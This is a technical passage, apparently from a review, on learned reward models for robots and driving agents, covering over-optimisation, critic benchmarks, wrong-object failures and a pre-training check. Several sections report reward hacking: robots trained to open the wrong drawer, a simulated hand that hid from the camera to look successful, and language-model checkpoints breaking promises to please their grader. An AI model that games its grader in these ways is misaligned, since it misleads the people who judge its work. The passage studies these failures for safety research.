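| 0 (no training) | 17% | 14% | 69% | .31 |
| 2 | 30% | 22% | 48% | .41 |
| 5 | 44% | 38% | 18% | .61 |
| 10 | 24% | 75% | 1% | .89 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1.00 |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, because both score well above the many episodes in which little happens. Once those episodes are nearly gone, the average score can rise further only by replacing successes with the few wrong-object failures that score 1.00. The success rate then collapses while the critic's average score keeps rising.

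A mean score per class is therefore not enough to predict the result of strong training. A developer also has to check which episodes score highest. Luo and colleagues checked this for 20,992 drawer episodes from policies that shared a second starting point, and 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. Their training runs produced both patterns.

### Over-optimisation

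Researchers call the decline in true performance over-optimisation, and they studied it first in language models. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the decline with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. It supplied the preferences for training smaller reward models and then scored the resulting answers. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from that starting point, and then fell.

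The reweighting formula helps explain the square root. If scores are correct and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, reweighting raises the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $K=\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a limit that comes from the critic's training data. In their model, a critic learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. Whatever method turns the comparisons into a critic, the true gain cannot exceed

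$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are better. Collecting more comparisons raises the data limit slowly. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about a third, even if every response is relevant.

The proof assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. A robot critic learns by generalising between similar videos, so developers can't put the size of its dataset straight into the formula. But the predicted form closely fitted Aouad and colleagues' language-model experiments, with R² between 97% and 99%, even though those critics could also generalise. A sensible KL limit therefore depends on how much the critic has learned, and a developer who reuses the limit from a better-trained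 critic may let the policy move too far from its starting point.

Developers who measure true success can detect over-optimisation, because success falls. But measuring success alone won't reveal a rise in wrong-object failures when success is rising too. Developers have to count those failures as well, so they need to know beforehand that the failures are worth counting.

### How a nearly perfect critic can train a bad policy

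*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), cited by Luo and colleagues, shows that low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces. This result weakens the usual defence of a critic, which is that its average error is small.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot doing the drawer task can either pull the middle handle, which opens the drawer 60% of the time, or hold its arm in front of the critic's camera in a pose that the critic always mistakes for success. The old policy uses the pose in one episode out of 1,000. The critic scores every real attempt correctly, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

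On the old policy's episodes, the critic's average error is 0.001. A test set of 500 such episodes has about a 61% chance of containing no example of the trick, in which case the critic would get a perfect result. But pulling the handle scores 0.6 on average, while the trick always scores 1. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected score uses the trick every time and never opens the drawer. Its regret is 0.6, the largest possible in this case.

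The average error was small because the old policy rarely used the trick, and training made the trick more common. A KL penalty partly limits that increase. With the penalty, training reweights the old policy's approaches by their average scores, because the robot can choose an approach but not whether a pull succeeds. If β is the penalty's weight, the trick accounts for 5% of episodes when 1/β is 10, 75% at 20 and 99% at 30.

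Making a one-in-1,000 behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. Making the wrong-object failure certain would require only about 2 nats, because the old policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of episodes. The KL penalty therefore holds back rare tricks much better than common mistakes.

The alternative is to update the critic as the agent changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a mismatch between the outputs a reward model learned from and those it later scores. Its method retrains the reward model during policy training and gives more weight to old examples that the new policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on text summarisation and chatbot tasks, even with retraining only once every several policy updates.

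In the camera example, the weight of a single labelled episode of the trick could grow up to a thousandfold, so training would push the critic strongly towards scoring it correctly. Reweighting can't help if the dataset contains no such episode. The method also requires the probability that the original policy would produce each example, which is hard to determine for robot videos collected from many laboratories and human operators.

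### Agents that can model their grader

All of these effects can occur in an agent that has no notion of a critic, because training makes whatever behaviour scores well more frequent. A capable language model may also represent its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and act on what it expects the grader to reward.

It is difficult to tell from scores whether a model is pursuing the intended task or the critic's approval. Both kinds of model get the same reward wherever the critic is right, so training favours neither. Where the critic is wrong, the approval-seeking model gets more reward, so training favours it.

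To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's language model o3 that had no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then tested the model on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

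A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar for coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, while their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

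The opposed preferences matter because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have inferred that users shared it. One weakness of the method is that both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking in the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents made honesty more prominent in general. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

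The effect may not be general. During a training course, vigji tried to replicate it in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published the same week, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might eventually explain such differences between models.

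O3 and Olmo 3 are language models, not embodied agents, and the drawer robot's policy is a much smaller network that receives no description of its critic. SIMA 2 is a closer case because it is a Gemini model fine-tuned to act in games, and it learns from another Gemini model's scores. Its developers could give two copies opposite beliefs about what the reward model prefers and what the player wants, and compare how the copies act in the game.

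## Benchmarks of critics, and whether they predict training results

Developers usually check a critic's accuracy before training a robot on its scores by using a benchmark, a fixed set of recorded episodes with trusted scores for comparison. A good result on the benchmark may not carry over to training, because training changes which episodes occur. The fullest case for checking whether it does comes from Lee and colleagues, who built the RoboReward dataset, the RoboRewardBench benchmark and two critics, then trained real robots with one of the critics.

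### Making failures out of successes

Robot datasets contain mostly successes, because people record them to teach robots by example. Lee and colleagues drew on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and gave every demonstration they used the top score of 5. A critic trained only on these demonstrations could match every label by always giving a score of 5.

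They therefore turned successes into failures by changing the instruction. In one video, a robot places a pepper in a pot on a stove. Had the instruction been to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video would show partial progress, since the robot did at least move the pepper. Had it been to clean the pot, the video would show no success at all. Two language models produced these substitute instructions:

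1. GPT-5 mini, from OpenAI, described the video, paying most attention to the last frame.
2. GPT-5 mini planned four ways for the video to fall short, ordered by how close each came to success.
3. Qwen3, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checked the set, and an inconsistent set went back for another attempt.

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and kept the original instruction. A video that stops as the gripper reaches the pepper then counts as a failure with little progress.

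Both methods work without a robot, but they create no new movements. The videos still show a competent robot that does a different task or stops early, rather than one that loses its grip or knocks the pot over. To include failures like these, Lee and colleagues added RoboArena, a collection of tests on one type of robot arm. People had chosen the tasks and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted those scores to the same five-step scale.

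### The rubric and the filter

The rubric considers only the state of the scene at the end of the episode.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1, no success | No change that matters for the instruction |
| 2, minimal progress | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3, partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4, near completion | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
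| 5, perfect completion | Every requirement met |

GPT-5 mini then checked each example against this rubric, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that passed. The prompt for this check is unclear about wrong-object failures. Its definition of a 1 gives handling the wrong object as an example, but its notes on telling a 3 from a 4 list "wrong object identity" as a reason for a 3. It also requires GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. If the instruction names the upper drawer and the robot opens the middle one, the example could end up with a score of 1 or 3, or be rejected.

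The full dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training and 2,831 for testing. No task description appears in both the training and test sets. One person reviewed each test example, and Lee and colleagues discarded any that the reviewer rejected. The reviewer could see the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it. "Human-verified" therefore means that the reviewer agreed with a score they were shown, which is easier than arriving at the same score alone. Discarding the rejected examples also probably removed some of the episodes that are hardest to judge.

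### What the ranking measures

Lee and colleagues compare critics by mean absolute error, the average distance between the critic's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

A perfect critic has an error of 0. If all five scores were equally common, a critic that always gave a score of 3 would have an error of 1.2.

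They tested 22 vision-language models, including two critics they made by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives a selection.

| Rank | Critic | Error, all data | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
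| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall figure is an equally weighted average of 23 subsets, so RoboArena counts for about 4% of the result even though it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes. The other 22 subsets come from Open X-Embodiment, so they contain successes and made-up failures. The ranking therefore mostly measures how well a critic reproduces scores that GPT-5 mini helped to create and approve.

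That may have helped GPT-5 mini to second place, ahead of the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B, which it beats easily overall. This is only weak evidence, because GPT-5 mini could be better with the other robots. The advantage of RoboReward 8B also shrinks on RoboArena, where fine-tuning reduced its error by only 0.079, compared with 0.227 overall.

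An ablation, in which Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B critic without some of its data, points the same way.

| Training data for the 4B critic | Error, all data | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

When trained without made-up failures, the critic did worse overall than the always-3 critic would on evenly spread scores, but it did as well on real failures as when trained with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena covers too few robots and situations to teach a critic about failure in general. That is plausible, but the same procedure produced the made-up failures in both the training and test sets, so some of the gain may come from learning to recognise the procedure's output. A test on real failures from many types of robot would settle this, but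 RoboArena has only one type.

Accuracy also varies widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one set of household tasks and 1.366 on tabletop tasks with a different robot. RoboReward 8B, which ranked first overall, had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels. These subsets contain at most 100 episodes each, so the figures are rough. Still, a developer with a two-armed robot would learn little from the overall ranking.

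The average also doesn't show the direction or size of the mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, gave a score of 5 to an episode in which the drawer stayed shut and 2 to one in which the robot opened it. When the model was prompted to describe the first video, its description said that the gripper closed on the handle and pulled. The robot had missed the handle, so the model had apparently described what usually happens in such videos. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example with a correct score of 1 that RoboReward 4B scored 4 and RoboReward 8B scored 5. Mistakes like these matter more in training than one-point errors, because they score a failure as high as a success.

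### Newer models on the same benchmark

The models in that ranking are about a year old. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer ones on the same 2,831 episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.554, lower than RoboReward 8B's, without any robot-specific fine-tuning by its users. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came close to RoboReward with 0.682. The best result was 0.400, from a critic that Leng and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, fine-tuned themselves. They attribute its lead over Astra to episodes in which the task was partly completed. Other recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.833) and Claude Opus 5 (0.882), did worse than the year-old GPT-5 mini.

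Comparing figures from different papers is risky, however. RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.665 in its own paper but 1.11 in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), and the higher error would have ranked it 16th instead of first. Adding the scoring method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduced the error to 0.72. On RoboArena alone, the critic's error is 0.768 in the original paper and 0.996 in *Robo2Process* (2026). Differences in the number of frames, the prompt and the way of averaging over subsets could all contribute. The disagreement over this one critic is larger than most gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

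Leng and colleagues also tested whether critics can find when an episode goes wrong. People had labelled each step of 40 episodes of two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or failed. GPT-6 Astra came close to the best critic at finding bad steps, whether suboptimal or failed, but it never used the "failed" label and so identified none of the 300 failed steps. In one example, it described a falling part but didn't call it a failure.

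The NVIDIA critic found 53% of the failed steps. It had trained on labels of the same kind, which gave it a better chance of learning what the annotators counted as a failure. It also labelled about 11% of the normal steps as failures. Because normal steps are much more common, at most about 27% of the steps it flagged were real failures. The critic could still be useful for choosing videos for a person to check, but using its output as a reward would penalise a lot of good behaviour.

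### From accuracy to training results

Lee and colleagues tested whether a critic's accuracy matters for training, using the same three simulated tasks on which they had compared forms of reward. They saved a critic at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and trained policies with each version until the policies stopped improving. More accurate versions produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

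This is good evidence that a critic becomes more useful as its training proceeds, but weaker evidence for choosing between two different critics. The early versions of one critic are probably worse at nearly everything, so any sensible measure of accuracy would correlate with the results. Different critics can reach the same average error in different ways. Suppose one critic is off by one point on 40% of episodes, at random, and another is right except on wrong-object failures, which make up 10% of episodes and which it scores 5 instead of 1. Both have an average error of 0.4. Under the reweighting rule, the first critic mostly slows learning, while the second rewards wrong-object failures as much as successes.

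Lee and colleagues compared critics on a real robot arm that had to move a toy monkey onto a towel or open a drawer. The arm's starting policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning algorithm improved it by choosing the noise from which each movement starts. They trained separate policies with rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and gave each policy 20 trials per task.

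| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The order matches the benchmark, where RoboReward 8B had the lower error. With 20 trials, a result of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, but its shortfall against the person could be. The interval doesn't account for chance in training, because there is only one result per cell and a second training run might have given a different result.

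Results from two critics and two tasks can show that a benchmark has some use, but not how much a given reduction in error will raise the success rate. Gemini was only 0.014 behind the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B on the benchmark, but nobody trained a robot with the untuned Qwen to see whether it would do as badly as Gemini. The comparison also covers only success rates. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer robot on RoboReward 8B, both the critic's score and the rate of wrong-object failures rose in all three runs.

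### Learning from comparisons between episodes

Robometer, the critic in the drawer experiment, takes a different approach to the shortage of failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that progress is hard to score in a failed episode. If a robot picks up a marker, drops it and picks it up again, it is unclear how much progress it has made at each moment. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. They collected over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures without scores, and trained Robometer both to estimate progress and to compare attempts.

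For successful demonstrations, Robometer learns to predict progress that rises evenly with time, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. For comparisons, it receives two videos and one instruction and predicts which video fulfils the instruction better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues made the pairs in three ways:

- They paired a success with a failure or a less complete attempt at the same task.
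- They paired episodes of two different tasks and used the instruction from one of them. The other episode then had a progress target of zero throughout.
- They paired a demonstration with a copy that partly runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The second kind of pair teaches the critic to take account of the instruction. But two tasks from such a varied collection will rarely differ only in which of three drawers the robot opens. This may be why Robometer distinguished tasks well in its developers' tests but scored opening the upper drawer almost as highly as opening the middle one.

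To test Robometer, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded episodes at three universities that neither it nor the other critics had trained on. The episodes showed six kinds of body, counting human hands, three of which were in Robometer's training data. The team measured the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful episodes. They also used Kendall's τ, which takes pairs of attempts of different quality at the same task and subtracts the share of pairs the critic orders wrongly from the share it orders correctly. The two measures behave very differently across three versions of Robometer.

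| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed episodes added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation barely changes, but the critic's ability to rank better attempts above worse ones doubles. A clock would score perfectly on correlation, because its reading rises steadily with time whatever the robot does. In a smaller version of the experiment, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained policies on two simulated tasks, and the policies learned fastest with the critic trained on comparisons and failures. The ranking measure is more informative than the correlation for choosing a critic to train with.

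Mean absolute error and τ also rank the two RoboReward critics differently. On RoboRewardBench, the 8B critic has a clearly lower mean absolute error than the 4B one, but on the new episodes the 4B critic has the higher τ, 0.50 against 0.47. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore compared Robometer with the 4B version in their own trials on a real arm. On a single-stage task, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, and training with RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward 4B left it at 20%.

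They attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give the maximum score when the robot picks up the wrong object. In these trials the score also determined when an episode ended, so a false 5 both rewarded the mistake and stopped the robot from correcting it. RoboReward's developers built it to score finished episodes, and its rival's developers ran the comparison, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere. The kind of mistake is more informative than the size of the gap, because the overall error did not reveal it.

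PhyCritic (February 2026) judges other models' answers to questions about the physical world. It first answers each question itself and uses its answer as a reference, so it relies less on how convincing the other answers sound. If it misinterprets the scene, though, its reference will also be wrong, and it may mark down a correct answer or approve one that repeats its mistake.

### Why driving rules disagree with people

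Driving researchers have the opposite starting point. They already have detailed programmed rules, and the difficulty is that following the rules is not always good driving. A common measure is EPDMS, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, which rates a planned path a few seconds long:

$$\text{EPDMS}=\Big(\prod_{m\in\text{penalties}} s_m\Big)\cdot\frac{\sum_{m\in\text{qualities}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m\in\text{qualities}} w_m}$$

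Each $s_m$ is between 0 and 1, and each $w_m$ is a weight. The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. The formula multiplies the penalties, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The qualities include safe distance in time, progress, lane keeping and comfort.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, applied this score to trained human drivers, who averaged only 0.90 on the test scenes despite perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The drivers lost points mainly on lane keeping and progress. The lane rule gives zero to a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if the driver is giving a stopped vehicle more room. The progress rule compares the distance covered with that of a reference planner, so a driver who slows down out of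 caution loses points.

To study these cases, Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of paths, each with one human-driven path and one from a fixed library. Lane keeping conflicted with progress in some pairs, while the paths in other pairs differed only in progress. The main author chose the better path in each of the 1,166 test pairs. For the training pairs, the team assumed that the human-driven path was better where lane keeping conflicted with progress, and used GPT-5 to choose the better path in the rest.

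DriveCritic is a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters. It receives camera images, a map with both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for lane keeping and progress. It first learned from 1,100 reasoning examples that GPT-5 wrote after being given the preferred answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the preferred path.

DriveCritic agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 and 41.4% for EPDMS. The EPDMS figure is a poor guide to how it performs in ordinary traffic, because Song and colleagues selected scenes in which they expected its rules to go wrong. Always choosing the path a person drove would have given 78.2% agreement, more than DriveCritic achieved, because the annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. DriveCritic isn't told which path that is, but it could have learned to recognise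 human-looking paths, especially as its training labels for the lane cases always favoured them. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths, DriveCritic chose the same path 81.8% of the time.

### Letting a model choose the rules

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the rules and use a vision-language model to decide which ones apply. For each of seven rules, the model outputs a relevance $g_m$ between 0 and 1, and ordinary code computes the rule's score $s_m$. The result is

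$$S=\frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

If a car moves over to pass a construction site, the model can set the relevance of lane keeping to zero, which removes that rule from the average. The code still measures distances, which vision-language models do poorly.

Sun and colleagues derived the training labels from people's judgements of whether the driving in 10,732 recorded segments was reasonable. If people approved of the driving but a rule gave it a low score, the rule counted as irrelevant in that scene. Otherwise, it counted as relevant. A second stage of training rewarded the model when the resulting scores put pairs of paths in the order people preferred.

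DriveJudge agreed with the human choice on 82.8% of Song and colleagues' 862 unambiguous test pairs, and DriveCritic agreed on 76.3%. A separate test used 1,083 clips of reasonable and unreasonable driving. DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip above an unreasonable one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. A smaller version of DriveJudge reached 78%, compared with 69% for a similarly trained model that gave scores directly, so the programmed rules helped.

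The formula has a weakness that EPDMS does not. It averages the collision rule with the others, so a collision lowers the score without reducing it to zero. If all seven rules were relevant and had equal weight, an otherwise perfect path that caused a collision would score 0.86. If the model wrongly judged the collision rule irrelevant, the same path would score 1. An agent training on these scores would benefit from any scene that made the model drop a rule. Sun and colleagues have tested DriveJudge only on recorded driving and leave its use as a reward to future work.

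*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) did train an agent on a vision-language model's preferences. Five of the six authors work at Waymo. The agent proposes 12 paths for a scene, and a frozen vision-language model describes the scene, lists the risks and picks the best path. The chosen path is then paired with each of the 11 rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation uses these pairs to make the preferred paths more likely relative to the rejected ones, with a weight β that acts like the weight on the KL penalty.

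Xu and colleagues measured the result using paths that people had rated, not the model that had picked the training pairs. The agent's score rose by 11.9%, so training on the model's preferences taught the agent something that people also value. But the test uses recorded scenes and is not closed-loop, so the agent never has to continue from a position that its own earlier choices put it in.

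## Training experiments that check the critic against ground truth

The robot that hid its failure from the camera was a made-up example, but something similar happened in 2017, when OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from short video clips, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

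Failures that look like ordinary work are hard to catch by watching the agent, and the strongest evidence about them comes from experiments with a control. Researchers train one agent on the critic's scores, in a simulator that also records where every object is. They train a second agent from the same starting point, with the same algorithm and number of episodes, on a ground-truth reward computed from those records. They then use the object positions, which the critic never receives, to count how often each agent fails in this way. If only the first agent develops the failure, and does so repeatedly across runs, the critic's scores are the likely cause.

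### What the drawer robot learned

Luo and colleagues ran this experiment on the drawer task. They trained five policies on Robometer's scores and five on how far the middle drawer ended up open, as a fraction of 54 mm. They trained others on RoboReward 8B, or on a recipe published by Robometer's developers that rewards predicted progress at every step until the success score passes 0.6. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, from the starting policy's 17.2% success rate and 14.1% wrong-object failure rate.

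| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend three to five points either way, so the small rise in wrong-object failures under the ground-truth reward could be chance. The larger rises under Robometer are unlikely to be chance. These failures rose by at least 9.2 points in all five Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any control run. If the choice of reward made no difference, a split this clean would occur in about one in 126 experiments. Three more runs of each kind on a second machine gave a similar result.

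With RoboReward 8B as the critic, the robot learned to open the wrong drawer about twice as fast as it learned to open the right one. The published recipe did no better. In a separate set of drawer episodes, its stopping rule fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

A second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, showed the same pattern more weakly. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while a ground-truth reward raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. This test is less clean because the policy had already trained on both critics in earlier work. Luo and colleagues also traced the new failures by comparing episodes from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among episodes that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object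 failures.

The ground-truth reward was also incomplete, because it depends only on the middle drawer. In training with this reward, episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also dragged out the upper one became 3.7 points more common.

In a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the diffusion policy to start from, Robometer sometimes produced outright over-optimisation. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Across two tasks and two critics, 11 of 20 such runs made wrong-object failures more common. A critic that is safe on one task may fail on another. The second critic, LIV, which measures how well the final image matches the instruction, never caused the problem in six drawer runs but caused it in all four of its stacking runs with a blue decoy cube.

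### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm without further training, using a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They tested the starting policy and three policies trained on each reward, mixing the order of the trials.

| Policy | Trials | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
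| Trained on ground truth | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Before the first trial, the team chose as its main comparison the wrong-object rate under Robometer against the rate under the ground-truth reward. The rate was 14.2 points higher under Robometer, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer at least 9 times in 40 trials, and no other policy did so more than 5 times.

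The rise in success after Robometer training is less certain, because 120 trials are too few to rule out chance. A developer who recorded only successes would have seen a modest gain and missed that the robot opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often.

### Why the usual checks pass

Before training, a developer would normally check that the critic separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect critic gets 1. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 episodes, which looks good.

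Of the 424 failures in that set, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, mostly episodes in which the robot achieved little. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$.850=\frac{72}{424}\times .539+\frac{352}{424}\times .914$$

Robometer distinguished successes very well from episodes in which little happened (AUROC .914), but it was close to chance at distinguishing them from wrong-object failures (.539). The easier comparisons make up 83% of the total, so the overall AUROC mostly reflects them. If a critic matched Robometer on those but always scored the wrong drawer above the right one, its overall AUROC would still be .76. If it never confused the two drawers, it would reach only .93.

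To test whether Robometer could tell the drawers apart, Luo and colleagues rescored stored episodes with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell to nearly zero, so the critic does use the text. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (.75) than those in which it had opened the top one (.60). RoboReward 8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Both critics' scores depended on the words "open" and "drawer" but depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

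The other usual check, that success rises during training, passed too, because successes and wrong-object failures rose together.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the reweighting rule into a procedure that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label every episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
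3. Score every episode with the critic.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

The procedure took between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels come from the object positions in simulation, but a person has to provide them on a real robot.

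The strictest test of the rule was the task of stacking a red cube with a decoy nearby, where the starting policy mostly chose by position. Robometer's scores also depended on position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. The rule therefore predicted trouble only when the decoy was in the second position. It predicted no trouble with a mixture of near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored the blue stacks very low and the policy made the same choice of position for both colours.

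| Task | Critic | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing episodes | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | .61 | .32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward 8B | .95 | .79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | .70 | .34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Robometer | .67 | .55 | 20% → 69% |
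| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | Robometer | .52 | .73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy of either colour in second position | Robometer | about .45 | .67 | 18% → 0% |

In the placement that the rule flagged, training on the ground-truth reward eliminated wrong-object stacks, while training on Robometer's scores more than tripled them. In the other two placements, training on Robometer's scores raised success to 88% and 84%. The flagged placement was one of these with the two cubes swapped.

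Two further studies tested a repair, bringing the total to nine correct predictions out of nine. The team made seven of these predictions before training and the other two, the Robometer drawer predictions, afterwards. Several studies share a starting policy, so this is weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be, but it is still a much better record than AUROC would have had.

The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Score gaps of .29, .16 and .07 in the first three rows all led to a rise of about 11 points. The check also depends on choosing the right competitors. In the sixth row, wrong-object stacks scored .52 and the average episode scored .34, so a developer who compared those stacks with all episodes, as in the drawer task, would have rejected a critic that worked well. Finally, the starting policy has to produce the failure often enough to give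 a meaningful average.

### Putting the other drawers back

If a critic fails the check, training more gently only delays the problem. Luo and colleagues also tried scoring each episode under both instructions, "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer", and subtracting one score from the other. This was worse, because it ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

Changing the images did work. After each episode, the simulator restores the state behind each of the eight frames and moves every object that the instruction does not name back to where it started. It then renders the frames again, and Robometer scores the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the robot arm beside two closed drawers. The mean score of wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the overall mean of .27, while successes still scored .61.

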